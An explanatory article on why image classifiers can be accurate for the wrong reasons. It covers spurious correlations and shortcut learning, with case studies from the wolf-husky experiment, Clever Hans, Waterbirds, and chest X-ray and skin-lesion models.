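# Trusting an image classifier for how it works: relevant evidence, spurious correlations and how to tell them apart

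## What does it mean for a classifier to be right for the wrong reason?

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "wolf" or "husky", or as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". People mostly judge classifiers by how often the labels are correct. But a correct label can depend on something irrelevant in the picture, such as the snow behind a wolf, and a classifier that relies on snow will go wrong when wolves appear on grass. Users therefore have reason to care how a classifier arrives at its labels as well as how many it gets right, although philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much the method matters once the classifier is accurate enough.

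### How classifiers learn and how developers test them

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each point, or pixel. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights using labelled examples rather than a written description of, say, a wolf. They run correctly labelled pictures through the network, measure how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the network has a decision rule, which is a fixed relation between pictures and labels.

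The training procedure favours any rule that gets the labels right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) points out that this kind of training settles on whatever features are enough to separate the classes in the training data. The procedure contains no information about which of those features a person would regard as making the animal a wolf.

A network can also fit its training pictures by picking up peculiarities of individual images, so developers hold some pictures back for testing. They usually split the collection at random into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they use only after training. Test accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly. A network that does well on the training set but badly on the test set has overfitted.

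Medical studies often report a different figure, the AUC, or "area under the ROC curve". Many classifiers produce a score, such as a probability of disease, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients correctly flagged against the share of healthy patients flagged by mistake, at every possible threshold. Google's *Classification* course page describes the area under that curve as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *area under roc curve* handout illustrates this by pairing every patient who has heart disease with every patient who does not, then counting the pairs in which the sick patient has the higher score. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.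 The measure is useful when a disease is rare. If 95 of 100 patients are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" has 95% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

Accuracy and AUC both describe performance on a particular set of pictures. A random split takes the test pictures from the same source as the training pictures and selects them in the same way, so the two sets share a distribution. The pictures may differ in use, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or when a wildlife camera that developers tested in January is still running in July. This is called distribution shift, and a score from a random split doesn't show how well a classifier will perform under it.

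### Wolves, huskies and snow

The snow example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people could find out what was wrong with it. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They took image features from an early layer of Inception, a network that Google had already trained, and used them to fit a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features to produce a probability. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

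Ribeiro and colleagues asked 27 graduate students, each of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, to judge this classifier. They first showed the students ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. It had mislabelled a wolf without snow as "husky" and a husky in snow as "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. The researchers then showed them the same photographs with explanations from LIME, their method for marking the patches of an image that count towards a prediction, and asked the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

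Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues call their sample small. The experiment also cannot show how often classifiers go wrong in this way, because it tested only one, which was built to do so. It had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. If seeing any explanation, good or bad, made students more suspicious, trust would have fallen in the same way. The rise from 12 to 25 in the number of students who mentioned the background is harder to explain this way, because they had to name the right feature. Yet students who named the background did not always distrust the classifier. Only two students failed to mention it in the second round, but three still trusted the classifier, so at least one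 must have named the background as a possible feature and trusted the classifier anyway.

In two of the ten photographs, the animal and background did not match. Without such photographs, a classifier that relies on the snow would make no mistakes, and its answers would give no reason for suspicion.

### Clever Hans

Psychologists met the same difficulty in the early 1900s, when a Berlin horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read and tell the date, answering by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, seems to have believed in these abilities, and a commission found no trickery in 1904. In *Clever Hans*, published in English in 1911, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described giving the horse the same kinds of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it and in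 8% when nobody did. With sums, he got 29 of 31 right when the questioners knew the total and 3 of 31 when they did not.

Pfungst next fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only two of 35 when he certainly could not. He was responding to the questioner's posture. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number, which stopped it. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. To confirm the explanation, Pfungst made the movements deliberately. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

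Hans's long run of correct answers was genuine, but it was evidence that he could read small movements, rather than that he could calculate, as spectators believed. More answers of the same kind would not have distinguished the two abilities, because a questioner who knew the answer also gave the cue. To distinguish them, Pfungst had to arrange situations in which the questioner's movements did not indicate the correct answer.

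### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Snow in the wolf photographs is an example of a spurious correlation: a statistical link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the collected data, but not because of what the label means. Despite the name, the link really exists in the data and may have a good cause. Cows appear on grass in most photographs because cows graze, but the correlation is spurious because a cow on a beach is still a cow. Other cases are more obviously accidental. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients' identification numbers correlated heavily with the outcome that a model had to predict.

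A shortcut is a decision rule in a classifier that uses a spurious correlation in the data. The rule does well on data like the training data but fails when the correlation changes. A classifier can learn from data full of spurious correlations without relying on all of them, so it is useful to distinguish shortcuts from the correlations themselves.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars). All three also pass a test on new pictures with the same arrangement, so such a test cannot show which one the network has learned. When the researchers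 moved the stars and moons to other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned location.

The outcome in this example depended on the design of the network as well as on the data. The network connected every pixel to every unit of its first layer, which makes position easy to use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the correct basis for classification. Location counts as a shortcut, and shape as the intended solution, because people looking at a star and a moon expect shape to matter. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people often agree about it.

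A shortcut differs from overfitting in when it fails. An overfitted rule fails on the ordinary test set, where developers can notice it, but a shortcut passes that test and fails only when a distribution shift breaks the correlation. The opposite of a shortcut is an appropriate process, one that relies on evidence relevant to the task and would keep working if incidental features of the input changed. Such a process need not resemble human vision. Geirhos and colleagues observe that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people. A classifier that detects disease from a tissue pattern that radiologists overlook could still have an appropriate process.

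### Trust and trustworthiness

People mean several things by "trusting" a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to use it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account, which borrows from sociological work on trust between people. By its definition, a person trusts a system if she believes that it will keep to some contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. A contract is any statement, written or not, of what the system is supposed to do. Being vulnerable means knowing that something undesirable might happen if the system fails. A loan officer who relies on an automatic credit score is vulnerable in this sense, because a wrong score can leave the bank with a borrower who defaults.

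By this standard, the husky study did not measure trust, because the students had nothing to lose. Jacovi and colleagues hold that merely asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task tests neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness. The students gave their opinion on whether the classifier deserved trust. That opinion is informative, but it may not predict how they would use a classifier if they had something to lose.

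The wolf classifier could meet the contract "separate wolves in snow from huskies without snow", but not "separate wolves from huskies", which is what most people would assume they were being offered. Jacovi and colleagues give the converse case of a two-way classifier that is correct only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows that it is reliable for one identifiable group of cases and unreliable for the rest, a user can reasonably rely on it for that group, though its overall accuracy has not changed.

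Trust is an attitude of the user, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, and either can exist without the other. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to change how well the system can keep the contract and see whether the user's trust changes too. If a polished screen design is what convinces a doctor, damaging the model will not change her trust, so her trust is unwarranted. It is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent. Distrust is likewise warranted when the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. In the husky example, the test would require a second classifier that relied on the animal instead of the snow and came with the same kind of explanations. If trust fell for the snow classifier but not for the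 other, the explanations would have produced warranted distrust in the snow classifier.

Intrinsic trust, one of two kinds of warranted trust, rests on the system's observable decision process, as when a patient trusts a doctor who supports her advice with respected studies. Jacovi and colleagues set two conditions for it. The user must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match the user's prior view of sound reasoning about the task. The first condition excludes explanations that are easy to follow but describe something other than what the model computes. Because of the second, even a clear explanation may not be enough. A layperson can follow every step of a small decision tree for an expert medical question and still have no basis for trusting it, because he does not know which steps a competent doctor would take. But it can be enough to know that certain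 things should play no part in the decision, even without a complete theory of the task. Most people know, for example, that snow in the background does not make an animal a wolf.

Extrinsic trust is based on behaviour. In this case, the patient trusts the doctor because of her long record of correct diagnoses, or because she graduated from a school known for strict examinations. For a classifier, the evidence may be test results, performance since it went into use, or the judgement of an expert who has examined it. Jacovi and colleagues describe this as, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme. It also has two conditions: both the model and the evaluation must be trustworthy. The evaluation is trustworthy only if its cases resemble those the user will later depend on, so that a model could not pass without being able to keep the contract. A test set of wolves in snow and huskies on bare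 ground would fail that condition, and the snow classifier could classify every image in it correctly.

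## Why does high accuracy fail to reveal a shortcut?

A random split almost guarantees that the test pictures contain the same spurious correlations as the training pictures. Suppose that 95% of the animals in a large collection of photographs stand in front of the background typical of their species, and a developer draws 1,000 photographs at random for testing. In about 19 of every 20 such draws, between 936 and 964 of the photographs will have a typical background. The training set has nearly the same share. During training, weight changes that make the network respond to the background reduce the error on most pictures, so the network comes to rely on the background. Relying on it also gives the right answer for about 95% of the test pictures, so the shortcut raises the score. A larger test set doesn't help, because it only brings the share of typical backgrounds closer to 95%.

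### A worked example with two cues

In an invented task, a classifier has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common. Each photograph contains two cues. The animal's shape indicates the right class 92% of the time (other objects sometimes hide part of the animal), and the background, pasture or desert, does so 95% of the time. Within each class, the two cues go wrong independently, so a misleading background makes a misleading shape neither more nor less likely.

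The best way to combine independent cues is to add up their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the weight it should get. This is ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.44 for shape and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for background. If a picture has the shape of a cow and the background of a camel, the evidence for "camel" is stronger by 0.50, which corresponds to a probability of about 62%. The most accurate rule therefore follows the background whenever the cues conflict. Since it also matches the background when the cues agree, it always gives the same answer as the background alone and scores 95%. A rule that uses only shape scores 92%, so a developer who compares the two by test accuracy will choose the background rule.

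On average, 1,000 test pictures divide as follows:

| | Shape right | Shape wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background right | 874 | 76 | 950 |
| Background wrong | 46 | 4 | 50 |

The background rule is correct in 76 of the 122 pictures where the two rules give different answers, so most of the disagreements count in its favour. Its weakness shows only in the 50 pictures where the background is misleading, all of which it gets wrong. The shape rule gets 46 of those right.

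Now suppose the developer's customers photograph animals in zoos, where the background matches the class only half the time. The background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape rule's stays at 92%. The shape rule is more accurate whenever the background matches the class in less than 92% of pictures.

The developer could have found this out from the original 1,000 pictures by sorting them into four groups: about 475 cows on pasture, 475 camels in the desert, 25 cows in the desert and 25 camels on pasture. The background rule scores 100% in the two large groups and 0% in the two small ones, while the shape rule scores about 92% in all four. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst, so here it is 0% for the background rule and about 92% for the shape rule. To calculate it, someone has to suspect that the background matters and record it for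 every picture. The estimate is also rough, because one picture in a group of 25 changes the score by four percentage points.

### Waterbirds

In the best-known test of this kind, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new scenes (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as "waterbirds" and all others as "landbirds". In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds in front of an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

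The test set has 5,794 pictures, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and its mix of backgrounds differs from the training set's. Sagawa and colleagues divided each class equally between the two backgrounds because the rare combinations would otherwise have had too few pictures to measure. When they reported average accuracy, they weighted the four groups by their shares of the training set, so their average estimates what a developer would see after an ordinary random split.

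ResNet-50, a widely used image network, was then trained in the ordinary way, which minimises the average error over all training pictures. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Its training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, because it labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions. It fitted those pictures without learning a rule that worked for new waterbirds on land. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) identifies these birds as the group where ordinary training fails. They make up 1.2% of the training set, so mislabelling every one in the test set would take only 1.2 points off the weighted average.

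Two further runs show how loosely the two measures are connected. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, average accuracy was 95.7% and worst-group accuracy 21.3%. When they instead stopped after one pass through the training pictures, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. Average accuracy thus varied by less than four points across the three versions, and worst-group accuracy by more than fifty. (The main purpose of their paper was a training method that raises worst-group accuracy.)

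Waterbirds is an artificial dataset. The researchers chose the misleading cue, made it strong, and knew which group each picture belonged to. Some of the labels also needed correction, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results for both the original and a corrected version. The dataset shows how much an average can hide, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how large such gaps are in ordinary collections.

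### Why training tends to find shortcuts

In the cow example, the network relies on the background because it is the more accurate cue. Networks can also rely on a cue that is only as accurate as the alternatives, or even less accurate. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts two terms from earlier work that help describe this. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which it matches the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. Predictivity is simple to calculate, but researchers have proposed several competing measures of availability. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple features over complex ones.

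Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained four standard networks on 50,000 pictures made of two halves, a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The researchers then replaced one half at a time with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen picture. The networks did no better than chance when the digit was replaced, but their answers didn't change when the photograph was replaced. They had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks, although a network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

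In a second experiment, the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones. The inputs were lists of 50 numbers. One number could separate the two classes with a single cut-off, but added noise made it right only 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 could separate them perfectly, but only with six cut-offs, because the classes alternated along it in seven bands. Small networks trained on all 50 numbers scored about 95% and relied on the noisy one alone. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the banded features and scored 100%. Simplicity bias therefore lowered accuracy even on the ordinary test set, and a developer could not tell from the 95% score that the network could have learned a better rule.

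These results come from data with obvious features, one clearly simpler than the other. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers have relied on such semi-synthetic data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. In a photograph of a cow, it isn't clear that grass is "simpler" than the cow by any measure that would apply to other pictures. The bias also depends on the design of the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar collages of digits and photographs and changed only the activation function, the non-linear step that each unit applies to its input. This shifted the network's reliance towards one half of the collage or the other, but did not remove shortcut learning altogether.

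More training data may help, but only in some cases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length, in bits, has two parts:

total length = length of the rule + N × (average cost of encoding one label using the rule)

Here N is the number of training examples. A simple rule is short but may predict the labels poorly, so each label takes more bits to encode. If a background cue is right 90% of the time and a shape cue is right 99% of the time, encoding a label takes about 0.47 bits with the background and 0.08 bits with the shape. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down, the total for the rule and the labels becomes smaller with the shape after about 2,600 pictures, and a learner of this kind would switch to it. In the cow example, it would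 never switch, because the background is the better predictor and more pictures from the same source only add to its advantage.

Marty and colleagues also describe how extra data can do harm. A large enough dataset can make it worthwhile to learn complex cues to where a picture came from, which predict the label well in that dataset but fail elsewhere. In their tests on coloured digits with added watermarks, networks changed the features they relied on roughly as the theory predicts. It is uncertain how far this result applies to other settings. Shah and colleagues' networks had enough data to learn the banded features but still relied on the noisy one, so networks trained in practice may switch features much later than an ideal learner would, or not at all.

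### Equal scores, different classifiers

In the cow example, a developer has to give up three points of test accuracy to get the shape rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of conflict a structural failure and argue that many failures come instead from underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. The task with stars and moons was underspecified, since a shape rule would have scored as well as the location rule that the network learned. In such a task, the developer doesn't have to give up accuracy to get a good classifier, but can't be sure that training will produce one.

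D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On the ordinary ImageNet test pictures, the fifty networks scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A network's score on the ordinary pictures was of little or no use for predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

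The fall in the average shows that pixelated pictures are hard for all fifty networks. The spread points to underspecification, because only the seed could have caused it. The experiment doesn't identify the features on which the networks differ, so it is not direct evidence that any of them uses a shortcut. But it does show that networks can look equal on the usual test and still differ in ways that matter later. Ten networks that detect eye disease caused by diabetes showed a similar pattern, with results that varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from training.

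### Chest X-rays and the hidden subset

An obvious remedy is to test on data from a new source, but earlier research seemed to show that this would rarely change which model people chose. Across many models and datasets, the models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on the new data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Some researchers concluded that harmful spurious correlations must be uncommon in practice.

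Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the new images, the correlation between a model's accuracy on familiar data and on the new data was 0.86, close to the maximum of 1. They then searched for a subset in which the relation was reversed, by giving each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusting the weights to make the correlation as low as possible while keeping the subset at a chosen size. The search found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on these images.

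A search like this could find a pattern that holds only by chance for the models used in it. The researchers therefore measured the correlation on other models, which had played no part in selecting the images. They also measured it on random subsets, where it stayed strongly positive, and on the images that models most often got wrong, where it was close to zero. This suggests that image difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. However, these checks do not rule out a difference in labelling. If the fifth collection used a different labelling convention for some kinds of image, the models that had best learned the original convention would lose the most accuracy on those images, whether or not they used a shortcut.

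Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. The label for "other" pleural conditions applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images in the fifth collection, so it was more common in the selected images but not unique to them. The researchers do not identify which features of the X-rays misled the models, and they doubt that every such feature can be described in words.

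The news coverage put the result more strongly. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. These percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation, which ranged from 6% of a collection of drawings to about 75% of the X-rays. But a negative correlation across 1,800 models is only a tendency, so it doesn't mean that the top model came last on a subset, let alone that it was the worst choice for each patient in it.

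### When a more varied test set is enough

A varied test set can expose a shortcut without anyone looking inside the network, provided that the misleading cue varies in it. X-rays from a second hospital don't help if both hospitals mark their images in the same way. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) uses a classifier that identifies a person's gender to describe two kinds of variation that an ordinary test set lacks. If everyone in the training photographs has black hair, the test needs people with grey hair, and the classifier is less confident about them. If hair colour goes with gender in the training photographs, the test needs people with the opposite pairing, and the classifier gets their gender wrong.

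The pictures that break the correlation must also be numerous enough to affect the reported score. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that an ordinarily trained network on Waterbirds was 98.1% accurate with the groups weighted as in training, 88.1% with all four groups weighted equally, and 70.7% in the worst group. A developer who saw only the equally weighted average would notice that something was wrong with the network, but would not know which birds it misclassified most often. In the X-ray study, even the direction of the trend was wrong for most images, and the average over the new hospital's patients did not reveal this.

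A developer who already suspects a cue can check whether it leads to errors by measuring accuracy separately for each combination of cue and label, provided the test set has enough pictures of each. This check can still miss errors caused by cues that nobody thought to vary. Worst-group accuracy is an average over the pictures in a group, so it can hide differences within that group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the smallest group of Waterbirds, most of the existing training methods it compared had notably lower worst-group accuracy, even though the pictures still belonged to the same four groups of bird and background.

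## Which image classifiers have been found to rely on shortcuts?

Researchers have documented shortcuts in classifiers of photographs, chest X-rays, skin lesions and factory products. Ribeiro and colleagues built their wolf and husky classifier to be bad, but most of these classifiers came from ordinary data and ordinary training, and they passed the usual tests. The misleading features came from the way people had collected the pictures, from treatment that patients had already received, from the equipment, or from the usual background of an object. (A much-repeated story about a tank detector that learned the weather instead of the tanks is poorly documented.)

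### Data collection

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics about small patches of the image, and the other was a deep neural network. Both matched the best test accuracy of the time on categories such as "horse", "car" and "train".

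The researchers then made heat maps, which score each part of a picture by its estimated influence on the prediction. The network's heat map of a horse picture highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heat map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming their source. These tags were distinctive of the horse pictures, and nobody had reported them before.

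Researchers have since disputed what that heat map proves, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the classifiers by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had labelled correctly, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

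The edits show that the classifier's answer depended on the tag, but the tag cannot explain all of its success, because four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the heat maps of the horse pictures and found four groups. The classifier relied on the tag in two groups, on the horse and rider in the third, and on hurdles and other things that appear around riders in the fourth. A single classifier can therefore use relevant evidence for some pictures of a class and a shortcut for others.

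An X-ray can carry traces of its origin all over the image, unlike the tag, which was visible in one corner. These traces can help a classifier predict disease when researchers merge collections with different shares of sick patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospitals. Pneumonia was the label on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

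The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. It was 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

The combined AUC can exceed both separate ones because it measures how often a sick patient is ranked above a healthy one, including when they come from different hospitals. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test set, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the higher score ranks all these pairs correctly. In about a quarter of the pairs, both patients came from the same hospital, so their scores tie, and the AUC counts each tie as half correct. The rule therefore reaches an AUC of about 0.86 without using any information from the lungs. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, based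 only on each hospital's pneumonia rate, and measured 0.861.

They also trained a network to recognise the hospital from the image, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per X-ray were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

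A network can recognise the hospital, but that doesn't mean the pneumonia network used this information. To test whether it would, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how these cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
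|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, the hospital gave no information about pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better the network scored at the training hospitals, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there were positive for pneumonia. The first row's 0.641, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730.

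The original network had learned something about pneumonia, since it did clearly better than chance within each hospital and in Indiana. The shortcut mainly inflated the combined score. Part of the difference between the hospitals may also come from labelling rather than disease, because at Mount Sinai the researchers counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

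Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers created a more extreme version of the same problem by taking all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then separated the classes perfectly. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, points out that most published papers took their negative X-rays from a collection of X-rays from children aged one to five. A network could have separated those children from adults with COVID-19 by body size.

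DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 using the methods described in earlier papers. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly taken from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They report an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks thus lost about half of their advantage over random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

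Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays scored 0.995 on held-out X-rays from the same sources but 0.70 on the first dataset. The researchers had expected the Spanish images to be safer training data, because the positive and negative images came from one region and one research team had published both. However, the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

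A fall in accuracy at a new hospital can have causes other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested two. To check whether their networks were needlessly complex, they tried simpler ones, which had the same gap in accuracy. They also checked whether the labels meant different things, because the Spanish patients had tested positive in the laboratory and did not all have visible signs of disease. The gap remained when they counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted such signs.

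Heat maps highlighted the lungs in some X-rays, but often highlighted the side markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers therefore swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one in two. For the positive X-ray, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%, so the marker was not the only feature behind that prediction. Swapping random patches of the same size seldom had so large an effect. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, raised the log-odds from −11.24 to −4.77. These large changes were in a few images, and they do not measure how much of the networks' overall accuracy came from markers or shoulders.

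DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts may also work at new hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from the front or the back, at both new and familiar hospitals. If these features are correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a network that uses them will keep part of its accuracy at the new hospital. Shortcuts may therefore have raised the external score of 0.76.

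*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one specific kind of difference between positive and negative X-rays. The networks could separate the classes by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This method can detect only the kinds of differences that someone has built a detector for.

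### Treatment already given

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a reproduction of a well-known model trained on the NIH X-rays. The reproduction's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, close to the published figure.

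A radiologist looking through the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain, and then recorded whether a drain was present for every collapsed lung in the test set. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated, rather than on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

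The gap alone does not prove that the network was responding to the tube. Patients with drains might have larger collapses that are easier to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected the labels to be more reliable for X-rays with drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that this collection's labels were taken from written reports without checking each image, and that some X-rays taken after treatment still have a positive label.

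*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provided better evidence, finding that networks gave higher scores for a collapsed lung when a drain was present. This held in two collections of X-rays, and for patients both with and without a collapsed lung, so larger collapses cannot be the whole explanation. But the study compared different patients, and removing the drain from an X-ray while leaving everything else unchanged would test more directly whether the networks rely on it.

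A test at another hospital might not expose this shortcut, because doctors everywhere use drains for collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues had argued earlier that a model that relies on common medical practice may keep its accuracy at new hospitals and still be of little use. In an emergency department, for example, patients arrive without a drain, so the model might miss a collapsed lung.

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a mole before removing it, and skin-lesion classifiers can treat these marks as a sign of cancer. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports on an earlier study of a network that separated harmless moles from melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. The network rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when they had markings next to them, which significantly lowered its specificity, the share of harmless moles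 it correctly cleared. This is probably because doctors mark the lesions that worry them, so ink and melanoma often appear together in the training pictures. A ruler could mislead a classifier in the same way if doctors mainly measure suspicious lesions.

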